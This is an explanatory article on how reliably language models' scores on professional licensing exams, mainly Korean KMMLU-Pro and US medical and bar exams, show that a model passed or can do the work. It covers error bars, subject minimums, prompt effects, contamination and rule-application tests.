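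standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For 80 correct answers out of 150, the standard error is √(0.533 × 0.467 / 150), or 4.1 percentage points, and it is almost the same for 84. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score, so it runs from 45% to 61% without thinking and from 48% to 64% with it. Both intervals include the pass mark.

If Claude's true accuracy on such questions were 53.33%, it would pass about 40% of exam papers, by getting 82 or more questions right. At 56%, it would pass about 66%. A model needs a true accuracy of about 61% to pass 95% of the time, and one below about 48% would fail at least 95% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o1 also scored between those limits, with 75 and 74 correct answers, so their fail verdicts are uncertain too.

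The two Claude results are also too close to show that thinking helped. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing models that answer the same questions item by item, because this removes much of the noise. But even if thinking corrected four answers and made no correct answers wrong, chance would produce four changes in the same direction one time in eight. Hong and colleagues also found no significant difference on this examination.

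### Another paper or another run

Miller treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger set that could have been asked. The standard error then describes how much a model's score would vary from one exam paper to another. This approach suits licensing examinations, since examiners write a new paper every year. The fit is only approximate, because examiners balance the topics, which makes papers more alike than random samples would be, and because some years' papers are harder than others.

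A model's score can also vary between runs on the same paper, because the software usually chooses each word partly at random. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this prediction noise and the variation between papers data noise. Their variances add up:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance

A researcher who wants to know whether a model can pass one particular paper needs to measure only the variation between runs. Finding out whether the model knows enough law to pass papers of that kind also requires an estimate of the data noise, the variation in score that comes from which questions a paper contains. Repeated runs on one paper cannot provide that estimate. A model that always gave the same answers would get the same score in every run, but its score on other papers would still vary.

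Averaging several runs therefore helps only up to a point. In an example from Miller, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. The variance of the average over K runs is then:

variance with K runs = variance with one run × (1 + 2/K) / 3

On 150 items, the standard error falls from 4.1 points with one run to 2.9 with four, but more runs cannot bring it below 2.4. *KorMedMCQA-V* averages three runs for each open model, which reduces the prediction noise but not the data noise.

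Making a model less random does not solve the problem either. For models without reasoning, Hong and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next word. Miller advises against changing this setting only to reduce noise. In Miller's true-or-false example, removing the randomness triples the data variance, because the model gets each question it was unsure about either always right or always wrong.

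The standard error formula also assumes that the answers are independent. If several questions share a case, a model that misreads the case may get all of them wrong. Miller found that allowing for such groups tripled the standard error on one reading test. For the 88 case-based questions of the Level II CFA paper, the usual formula gives a standard error of 5.2 points at an accuracy of 60%. If the questions came in groups of four and the model always got each group entirely right or entirely wrong, the standard error would be 10.4 points.

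### Intervals for short subjects

The usual interval is too narrow for small sets of questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with a known true accuracy and found that nominal 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. They recommend treating each part of a benchmark separately and using either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval:

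(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

GPT-4 answered 8 of 20 questions correctly in public health and medical law, which just met the subject minimum. The 95% Wilson interval (z = 1.96) for that score runs from 22% to 61%, so the score is weak evidence that GPT-4's true accuracy was above 40%. For 20 correct answers out of 20, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, while the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%.

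### How subject minimums multiply chance failures

Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 50% in every subject, each subject has 20 items, and the minimum is 40%, or eight correct answers. With right and wrong equally likely, all 2²⁰ patterns of answers have the same probability. Counting the patterns with seven or fewer correct answers gives the chance of failing one subject:

(1 + 20 + 190 + 1,140 + 4,845 + 15,504 + 38,760 + 77,520) / 1,048,576 = 13.2%

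The model passes a given subject 86.8% of the time and all five about 49% of the time (0.868⁵). If filtering leaves 12 items in each subject, the minimum becomes five correct answers, because 40% of 12 is 4.8. The chance of failing a given subject then rises to 19.4% (794 / 4,096), and the chance of passing all five falls to about 34% (0.806⁵). Part of that fall comes from rounding up, since five out of 12 is 41.7% rather than 40%.

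The table gives the chance of clearing all five minimums.

| True accuracy in every subject | 40 items each | 20 items each | 12 items each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | 49% | 34% |
| 55% | 91% | 74% | 55% |
| 60% | 98% | 90% | 74% |

These figures assume the answers are independent, both within a subject and between subjects. If a model tends to do well or badly in all subjects on the same paper, its failures overlap and it clears all five more often. Whatever the link between subjects, a 13.2% risk of failing each one means the chance of clearing all five is between 34% and 87%. If answers within a subject are linked, for example because one misunderstood statute causes several errors, a chance failure is usually more likely.

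The table covers only the subject minimums, as Hong and colleagues did when they applied the rule for judicial scriveners. The usual Korean rule also requires an average of 60%, which a model with a true accuracy of 50% would rarely reach. Under that rule, chance matters most for a strong model with one weak subject. A model with a true accuracy of 80% in four subjects and 45% in the fifth averages 73%, but it would miss the minimum in the fifth on 25% of papers with 20 items per subject and 30% of papers with 12.

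Claude must have been much weaker in at least one subject to fail the accountants' examination with 79%. If it were equally accurate in every subject, it would get fewer than eight of 20 items right in a given subject, and so miss the 40% minimum, less than once in 10,000 papers. Chance may still have decided whether its score in a weak subject fell just below 40%.

### Wrong passes and wrong failures

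Testing specialists have studied the same problem in people. Nobody can observe a person's true ability, so they simulate candidates whose ability is known and count the wrong decisions. In *Estimating Classification Accuracy for Complex Decision Rules Based on Multiple Scores*, Douglas and Mislevy (2010) developed a simulation method that works with any combination of pass conditions.

In *Testing in Higher Education*, Yocarini (2019) used this approach for a first year of university with eight or 12 tests, based on the grades of psychology students in Rotterdam. The study simulated 500 groups of 2,000 students for each of 144 sets of conditions. The table shows the average results when students needed an average grade of 6 out of 10. "Qualified" students are those whose true scores meet this rule.

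| Minimum grade in each test | Qualified students who failed | Unqualified students who passed | All students misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real minimum) | 3% | 55% | 14% |
| 3 | 6% | 48% | 15% |
| 4 | 12% | 41% | 18% |
| 5 | 25% | 29% | 25% |
| 6 | 37% | 14% | 17% |

Requiring a minimum grade of 4 and an average of 6 resembles the Korean 40/60 rule, although a Dutch grade is not a percentage of correct answers. The minimum of 4 quadruples the share of qualified students who fail, compared with having no real minimum, but it also stops some unqualified students from passing. These rates are specific to the simulations, which include resits, so they cannot be applied directly to language models.

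*The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components* examines a case in which 147 medical students had to pass three tests. Its statistical model predicted about eight failures, close to the seven that occurred. The published proportions imply that about five of the eight predicted failures would be students whose true ability was sufficient. This can happen when nearly all students are competent, because even a small error rate among them can produce most of the failures.

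Requiring a pass in every part tends to give less reliable verdicts than using a combined score, as *Investigating assessment standards and fixed passing marks in dental undergraduate finals* notes. The minimums are still worth keeping because they expose gaps that a combined score can hide, but each subject needs enough items to make its result reliable.

Some examining bodies adjust the pass mark for error. *Possibility of using the yes/no Angoff method as a substitute*, a study of the Korean physician examination, includes a version that lowers the experts' mark by one standard error of measurement, the typical error in one candidate's score. Claude's standard error is four points. Lowering the Korean lawyers' mark by that amount would turn Claude's failure without thinking into a pass, while raising it by the same amount would turn Claude's pass with thinking into a failure. Raising the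 mark makes more sense before deployment, when wrongly passing a model is more dangerous than wrongly failing it.

*Making students' marks fair* points out that measurement error matters mainly for candidates near the pass mark. Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 96.7% on the 2023 Korean physician exam paper, with a standard error of one point. That is almost 37 points above the pass mark, so its overall score would be high enough to pass practically any similar exam paper.

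### Prompt language and unreadable answers

The standard error does not account for faults in the test conditions. Llama 4 Scout's score on KMMLU-Pro was 29 points lower with Korean instructions than with English ones. On 2,822 items the standard error is below one point, so the gap is too large to be due to chance.

The answer format probably explains much of it. The Korean instructions required models to put the final letter after the Korean word for "correct answer", and the scoring program searched for that word. Hong and colleagues found that the Llama 4 models ended their replies with an English phrase, "The best answer is". The program's second, more flexible search still required either the Korean word or a letter followed by a bracket.

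If an unreadable answer counts as wrong, the effect on the score is:

reported accuracy = share of readable answers × accuracy on readable answers

If Scout answered equally well under both sets of instructions, the program would have to fail to read about half of Scout's replies to produce the whole drop. The paper does not give the number of unreadable replies, so it is unknown how much of the drop comes from format and how much from weaker answers.

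Other models were much less sensitive to the language of the instructions.

| Model | English instructions | Korean instructions | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 58.14% | 28.74% | 29.40 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 68.10% | 57.15% | 10.95 |
| QwQ 32B | 63.94% | 59.95% | 3.99 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.33% | 70.62% | 0.71 |
| o4-mini | 69.65% | 69.10% | 0.55 |
| Grok 3 mini | 65.08% | 64.89% | 0.19 |

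All 11 models in the full comparison scored higher on KMMLU-Pro with English instructions, but this does not show that English is generally better. The comparison includes only models whose main results came from English instructions, which Hong and colleagues had chosen because they gave those models the higher average. For six of the 11, the difference was less than one point.

The choice of prompt also makes one pass count hard to interpret. The main results list Qwen3-14B with thinking at 60.18% accuracy, its score with English instructions, but its results by licence average 59.48%, its score with Korean instructions. The reported accuracy and the two passes may therefore come from different runs.

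### Choosing the best setting

Reporting the better of two results inflates a score even when the two settings are equally good, because the higher result is more likely to have benefited from chance. If each score has an independent random error with standard deviation σ, the higher of two is on average 0.56σ too high, the best of five 1.16σ and the best of ten 1.54σ.

Different prompts on the same paper are tested on the same questions, so only the prediction noise counts towards σ. With the proportions in Miller's example, σ is about 3.3 points on 150 items. Choosing the best of two prompts would add about 1.9 points to the score on average, and choosing the best of five would add 3.9, or almost six correct answers. The effect on the chance of passing can be larger, since a model that passes a paper in 40% of runs has a 92% chance of passing at least once in five.

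In KMMLU-Pro the inflation from this source is probably less than half a point, because Hong and colleagues chose one language per model using its average over two benchmarks with a combined 5,409 questions. They also had a practical reason for the choice, because a score that mostly measures a formatting fault is a poor measure of legal or medical knowledge. However, the choice makes the results less representative of what a Korean user would get with Korean instructions.

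The risk of an inflated score is greater when researchers try many settings on one exam, as Bommarito and Katz did with GPT-3.5 on the US bar practice exam. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the prompt on an earlier year's exam and reporting the result on a new one. *KorMedMCQA-V* also avoided choosing a favourable prompt for each model by using the same prompt for all of them and accepting small variations in the answer format.

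### What more reasoning improved

Hong and colleagues compared 11 pairs of models with and without reasoning. In 10 pairs, the model with reasoning did better on the accountancy items, so the improvement there is unlikely to be chance. They marked five of Claude's 14 score changes as significant, but a standard two-sided test on the published scores and item counts confirms only the rise in accountancy from 68.27% to 78.85%. An item-by-item comparison might confirm more, but it would require Claude's individual answers.

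The weaker gains in law are less certain. On the scrivener items, eight of the 11 pairs improved, one stayed the same and two got worse, including Claude. Only one change was marked as significant. The examination has only 198 items, so these results do not show that reasoning is useless for law. Miller uses the same number of items in an example of how large a difference must be for researchers to detect it 80% of the time. The difference must be about 13 points with one answer to each question, or about 7 points with ten. (Miller gives 7.5, after a slip in calculating the variance.) Claude's drop of 5.6 points with thinking is below both figures.

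The gains were much clearer on the Korean physician questions with images. *KorMedMCQA-V* compares instruction-tuned and reasoning versions of the same models. With the reasoning version, Qwen3-VL-8B's score rose from 53.8% to 74.2%, and Ministral 3 14B's from 56.5% to 72.7%. With 1,534 questions, the standard error of each score is at most about 1.3 points. The smaller Ministral 3 3B gained only 3.4 points, so the benefit depends on the model as well as the subject.

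### What to report

Researchers should publish the number of items in each subject alongside the subject scores, so that readers can calculate confidence intervals. They should also give each model the examination several times with a prompt fixed in advance, and report the results of every run and the number of unreadable replies.

A single reliability figure is a poor guide to how certain a verdict is. *The standard error of measurement is a more appropriate measure of quality*, a study of British physician examinations, warns against relying on reliability when candidates differ little in ability. The same caution applies to models, because a benchmark can separate weak models from strong ones very reliably and still leave the verdict uncertain for a model near the pass mark.

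Reports should also include the probability of passing a comparable paper. The invented candidate with 80% in civil law, 70% in tax law and 35% in accounting failed the 40/60 rule by one answer. A candidate whose true accuracies matched those scores would reach the accounting minimum on 40% of comparable papers and meet both conditions on a little over a third.

That calculation treats the observed scores as exact. A better one allows for uncertainty about the true accuracy. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method that estimates a range of plausible accuracies from the number of questions a model got right and wrong. A researcher can draw one accuracy from each subject's range, simulate a new exam paper, apply the official rule, and repeat this thousands of times. The share of simulated papers that pass is the probability of passing.

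This method gives Claude about a 43% chance of reaching the Korean lawyers' pass mark without thinking and a 61% chance with thinking. "Undecided" would describe both results better than "fail" and "pass".

The calculations take little extra work because evaluation programs already record whether each answer was right. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, uses these records to calculate intervals and compare models. According to its documentation paper, most language model evaluations are still published without error bars.

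## Does passing the examination show that a model can do the work?

A model could be almost certain to pass every comparable paper and still be unfit to practise. The usual argument from a pass to competence runs as follows:

1. The examination measures knowledge that practice needs.
2. People who have this knowledge acquired it along with training and supervised experience.
3. A model's score reflects the same knowledge.
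4. The model is therefore fit to practise.

The conclusion would not follow even if the other three statements were true, because the one about training describes only people. The other two also need evidence.

### Do people with higher scores do better work?

The best evidence comes from medicine. Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025), in *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, linked the records of 150,907 Pennsylvania hospital patients with one of five serious conditions, such as stroke or pneumonia, to their physicians' scores on the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). After adjustment for differences between patients, physicians and hospitals, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 6% lower odds of death in hospital (95% interval 1% to 11%). About 2.7% of the patients died, so the difference is roughly one death per 640 patients.

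ABIM's *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* (2024) reports a similar result for the American Board of Internal Medicine's certification examination, which physicians take after specialist training. The study covered 455,120 hospital stays and 6,898 newly trained hospitalists, physicians who specialise in treating inpatients. Patients whose physician scored in the top quarter had an 8% lower risk of dying within seven days than those whose physician scored in the bottom quarter.

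Both results come largely from the organisations that run the examinations. The Sheriff of Sodium's *Journal Club* (2024), a medical blogger's critique of an earlier analysis of the Pennsylvania data, raises this conflict of interest. It also objects that the analysis credited each patient's outcome to one physician, although hospital care is teamwork, and that it left out hospitalists. The ABIM study does cover hospitalists. *Journal Club* adds that physicians with high scores may do better later because their scores helped them get into training programmes at better hospitals.

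The new analysis separates differences between hospitals from differences between physicians, but it still assigns each patient to a single physician. It also found that patients of foreign-trained physicians had 17% lower odds of dying, a larger difference than the one associated with examination scores. Physicians evidently differ in ways the examination does not measure.

Supervisors' ratings of young physicians are only weakly related to the physicians' examination scores. *USMLE step 1 and step 2 CK as indicators of resident performance*, a review, cites a national study of emergency medicine in which scores on the second part of the examination had correlations of 0.02 to 0.12 with supervisors' ratings. Even a correlation of 0.12 explains only 1.4% of the variation in ratings (0.12²). But the ratings may be a poor measure of performance, since the ABIM study found no link between supervisors'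 ratings and patient outcomes.

The evidence in law is weaker. A Nevada study compared new lawyers' bar examination results with ratings from supervisors, other lawyers and judges. Multiple-choice scores had a "negligible, although positive" relationship with rated effectiveness (Nevada Lawyer, 2023). The written parts did little better overall, although they correlated modestly with the judges' ratings. In *Licensing exams get a failing grade*, Caldwell (2015) reported knowing of no study that linked psychotherapists' examination results to safe practice.

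The Pennsylvania and Nevada studies probably understate the value of the examinations, because they include only people who eventually passed. They cannot show whether the candidates who never passed would have made much worse physicians or lawyers. It is therefore reasonable to accept that medical examinations measure knowledge that physicians need in practice. The equivalent claim for the bar examination is plausible, but the data hardly support it.

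### What training adds to a score

Every physician in the Pennsylvania data had finished medical school and treated patients under supervision, so the 6% difference is between trained physicians with higher and lower scores. A language model that passes has the score without the training. The data include no candidates like that and cannot be used to predict how well one would treat patients.

Licensing examinations leave many professional skills untested. Merritt, Curcio and Kaufman point out in *Enhancing the Validity and Fairness of Lawyer Licensing* that a two-day written examination cannot test whether a lawyer can counsel clients, investigate facts or negotiate with an opponent. Caldwell describes therapists' examinations as a test of minimal knowledge, with no claim to measure skill. This design is sensible for people because a licensing body can check the rest through degree requirements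 and supervised hours.

*Decoupling the United States Medical Licensing Examinations (USMLEs) From the Medical Curriculum* lists work ethic and time management among the qualities that a multiple-choice score cannot capture, but a model has little need of either. It does need to notice when a patient has left out an important symptom or a client has asked the wrong question. Developers may have trained a model to do this, but its examination score is not evidence that the training worked.

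### Has the model seen the questions before?

A model can also score well because its training data contained the questions and their answers. To look for copies, researchers search a collection of text for every run of n consecutive words in each question, and they flag the question if enough of its runs appear there.

The invented question "Which document must the buyer file within thirty days?" has nine words and therefore five runs of five consecutive words. A verbatim copy matches all five runs, but a copy on a preparation website with "purchaser" instead of "buyer" matches none, because "buyer" is the fifth word and appears in every run. Matching runs of three words would catch the altered copy, but it would also flag every unrelated page that contains "within thirty days".

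Hong and colleagues used this method on the older KMMLU and found that 1.88% of it overlapped with the web collection FineWeb2, so the method can detect Korean examination questions when they are present. They found no matches for KMMLU-Pro in FineWeb2 or in KMMLU's training and validation sets, and they call KMMLU-Pro free of contamination.

The evidence does not fully support this claim. The search would miss reworded or translated questions and copies in private training data, and a web collection assembled before an examination took place cannot contain that examination. Of the 2,822 items, the 823 for lawyers, physicians, dentists and pharmacists came from two benchmarks published in 2024, so developers could have downloaded them before KMMLU-Pro existed.

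An exam paper written after a model's training data was collected gives much better protection against contamination, which is why Hong and colleagues promised a new edition of KMMLU-Pro every year. The copy downloaded for *KLEAR* on 9 June 2026, eleven months after the benchmark's release, still had the original 2,822 questions, so the promised update had apparently not appeared. Any developer who gathered training data after July 2025 could have included the whole benchmark with its answers, so a high score from a recent model is weaker evidence than the same score was in 2025.

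Even when an examination paper is new, a model can benefit from having read many years of old ones, because examiners return to the same topics. Human candidates also practise on old papers, so this is hardly a reason to reject a model's score. In the Thai bar study, where the questions were new, three of the eight models still reached the pass mark.

### Changing the wording and the options

Researchers can also test for memorisation by altering the questions. Ul Haq and Cabot (2026), in *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?*, gave 60 models 1,171 questions from 30 sample examinations for software testers. The certificates are voluntary, the pass mark is 65%, and the sample papers are online with their answers. Only OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash passed all 30.

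Ul Haq and Cabot then tested those two models on altered questions. For each model, they picked questions that it had answered correctly, up to one per difficulty level from each examination, and changed them in six ways. This produced 515 altered questions per model, and a certified tester checked that the meaning had stayed the same. GPT-5 answered 482 correctly (93.6%) and Gemini 471 (91.5%).

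| Change to the question | GPT-5's errors | Gemini's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Some words replaced by synonyms | 3 | 8 |
| One neutral sentence added | 4 | 7 |
| Several neutral sentences added | 5 | 8 |
| Options put in a different order | 4 | 5 |
| Irrelevant options added | 5 | 7 |
| All options irrelevant, with "none of the above" added | 12 | 8 |
| All changes | 33 | 44 |

(Gemini's six counts add up to 43, one short of the published total.)

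Both models started from 100% on the selected questions, so their scores could only fall. Some of the original correct answers were probably lucky, and a second run on the unaltered questions would also have produced some errors. The loss of 6 to 9 points therefore overstates the effect of the changes.

A loss of this size would change the result only where the model had passed narrowly. GPT-5 answered about 84% of all the original questions correctly. Its lowest scores were 66.2% in game testing and 67.5% in gambling industry testing. If every score fell by the same proportion as on the altered questions, these two would drop to about 62% and 63%, and GPT-5 would fail those examinations but still pass the other 28.

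Most of the changes were mild, however. A model that has memorised the content of the right answer can still pick it after the options are reordered, and probably also when a few words in the question are replaced with synonyms. Replacing all the options is a harder test because it removes the memorised answer. GPT-5 did worst on this test, getting about 14% of the questions wrong.

All 60 models got the same 15 of the original questions wrong, although the official answers were online. One question is about a typical input device for games, and the official answer is "touch screen" rather than "joystick" or "steering wheel". Knowledge of gaming is little help with this question, but a model that had memorised the answer key would have got it right. The shared errors therefore also suggest that the models had not simply learned the key.

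### Knowing a rule and applying it

Replacing words with synonyms or reordering the answer options does not change the task. Professional work often requires a person to apply a familiar rule to an unfamiliar case, and models tend to be less accurate on questions that require more of this. In the software testing study, GPT-5 answered 97% of the recall questions correctly but only 76% of the analysis questions. The analysis questions may also have covered more obscure subjects, so the comparison does not isolate the ability to apply knowledge.

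*KLEAR*, published in November 2026, tries to separate the ability to apply knowledge from the ability to recall it. It first used GPT-5.4 to label 7,340 questions from three Korean benchmarks by how much application they require. GPT-5.4 labelled 50.6% of the questions in KMMLU-Pro as needing only recall. A model that answered all of those correctly and guessed among five options on the rest would score about 60%, the average that most Korean licences require. The labels are approximate, since GPT-5.4 agreed exactly with human annotators on about 69% of a sample.

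The team then wrote harder questions that use the same knowledge. At the middle level, one rule is relevant and the model must judge whether the facts meet its condition. At the top level, two or more rules compete and the model must decide which one governs the case. For example, a recall question might ask how long a tenant has to appeal against an eviction. A top-level question could describe a tenant who was in hospital when the notice arrived, and ask whether the usual deadline or an exception applies.

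For each source question, GPT-5.5 listed the facts and rules needed to answer it and wrote new questions that had to stay within that list. With the list, 1.9% of the drafts required outside knowledge, compared with 20.4% without it. The team kept a draft only if it passed an automated review, a weaker model answered it incorrectly and human annotators approved it. Of 1,964 drafts, 287 met all three conditions, and 90 of those were based on KMMLU-Pro.

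The table shows accuracy on the questions derived from KMMLU-Pro and on a matched set, in which each of 30 source questions had new versions at both levels.

| Model | KMMLU-Pro, one rule | KMMLU-Pro, competing rules | Matched set, one rule | Matched set, competing rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 100.0% | 92.9% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 100.0% | 77.1% | 93.3% | 81.7% |
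| Qwen3.5 | 75.0% | 68.6% | 76.7% | 58.3% |
| GLM-4.7 | 55.0% | 48.6% | 65.0% | 56.7% |
| K-EXAONE | 50.0% | 37.1% | 46.7% | 40.0% |
| A.X K1 | 45.0% | 27.1% | 51.7% | 21.7% |
| Solar Open | 30.0% | 21.4% | 38.3% | 23.3% |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 25.0% | 21.4% | 33.3% | 20.0% |

On the matched set, seven of the eight models did worse on the questions with competing rules than on the source questions, and GPT-6.1 Sol did equally well on both. For the three Korean models (K-EXAONE, A.X K1 and Solar Open), the share of errors caused by misapplied knowledge rose from 37.3% on the source questions to 76.9% on the questions with competing rules.

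The team also gave the models the relevant facts with each question. This resolved most errors on the one-rule questions, where every model except Aya Expanse reached at least 83.3% accuracy. On questions with competing rules, accuracy still ranged from 62.7% to 94.3%. Adding statements about how the rules relate, such as which is the exception, raised accuracy by another 2.9 to 15.3 points. A lawyer who gives a model the statute could therefore still get a wrong answer because the model applied the wrong provision.

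These scores cannot be compared with a pass mark, because the team started from questions that at least two of the three Korean models had answered incorrectly, then discarded drafts that the weaker model could solve. The annotators were professional data annotators rather than lawyers or physicians, so the answers rely heavily on GPT-5.5's knowledge of Korean rules. GPT-6.1 Sol may have benefited from having the same developer as GPT-5.5. The differences between the two levels are more trustworthy than the scores, although they are based on only 30 source questions.

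### Simulated patients

A multiple-choice question gives the candidate all the facts, but a psychiatrist has to get them from the patient. *MentalHospital* (2026) tested 12 models, 14 medical trainees and eight experts in simulated psychiatric encounters. Baichuan-M2, the strongest of the specialised medical models, scored on average 27 percentage points below the trainees and 37 points below the experts on five objective measures of clinical competence.

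In the subjective ratings, the best models scored higher than the experts on expressed empathy (2.16 against 1.22), diagnostic rigour (3.14 against 2.54) and appropriateness of treatment (3.48 against 2.96). The experts scored higher on interviewing (4.25 against 3.72) and slightly higher on writing clinical notes.

The models compared well in judging diagnoses and treatments, which examinations test, and worse in gathering information, which multiple-choice papers leave out. This fits the doubts about whether passing an examination shows that a model can do the work. But the patients were simulated, and the comparison does not relate each model's performance to its score on a licensing examination. A direct test would compare the two for the same models, preferably with real patients.

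### What the American examining body has said

In February 2023, after reports that ChatGPT had passed the American medical licensing examination, the organisation behind the examination said there was "insufficient evidence" for the claim (USMLE, 2023). The studies had used practice questions or another company's preparation material, and had left out questions with pictures or heart sounds, as well as computer-based simulations of patient care. The organisation found ChatGPT's success on the practice questions unsurprising, because the medical knowledge they test is widely available online.

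The statement disputes whether a model had passed, but does not address whether a model that passed would be fit to treat patients. It also said that models might improve dramatically, and they have. Leading models now answer most examination questions with images correctly, so the objection about missing images is much weaker. The simulations are closer to clinical work, and a multiple-choice score still does not measure performance on them.

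USMLE has separately cited the Pennsylvania research as evidence that its examination assesses "competencies essential to patient care". An examination can be a good test for people who have trained as physicians and still be inadequate for a program that has not.

### What a pass is still evidence of

Even so, a model that passes a new examination paper by a wide margin, and keeps its score when researchers alter the questions, very probably knows much of what the examination covers. That knowledge is most of what matters for some uses, such as helping a student revise or reminding a pharmacist of a drug interaction.

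For unsupervised work, a failure is more informative than a pass. Suppose half of a group of models can do a certain job. Of those that can, 95% pass the examination, and of those that cannot, 80% pass, because they have the knowledge but lack some other ability. The chance that a model can do the job, given that it passed, is:

0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) = 54%

Passing raised the chance that the model can do the work only from 50% to 54%, whereas failing would have lowered it to 20%. As more models pass, a pass becomes less useful for distinguishing the capable ones from the others. A failure remains strong evidence only if it reflects missing knowledge rather than a formatting fault or bad luck near the pass mark.

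The value of a pass also depends on who uses the model. *Caveat Lector* (Mik, 2024) argues that fluent legal prose tempts readers to trust it, and that users who know less about law will detect fewer errors. This point about users still holds, although the paper's claim that language models cannot reason now looks much weaker. A lawyer can supply the training and experience that the model's score does not cover by checking whether it asked for the right facts and chose the right rule, but a client who consults the model alone usually cannot do this.
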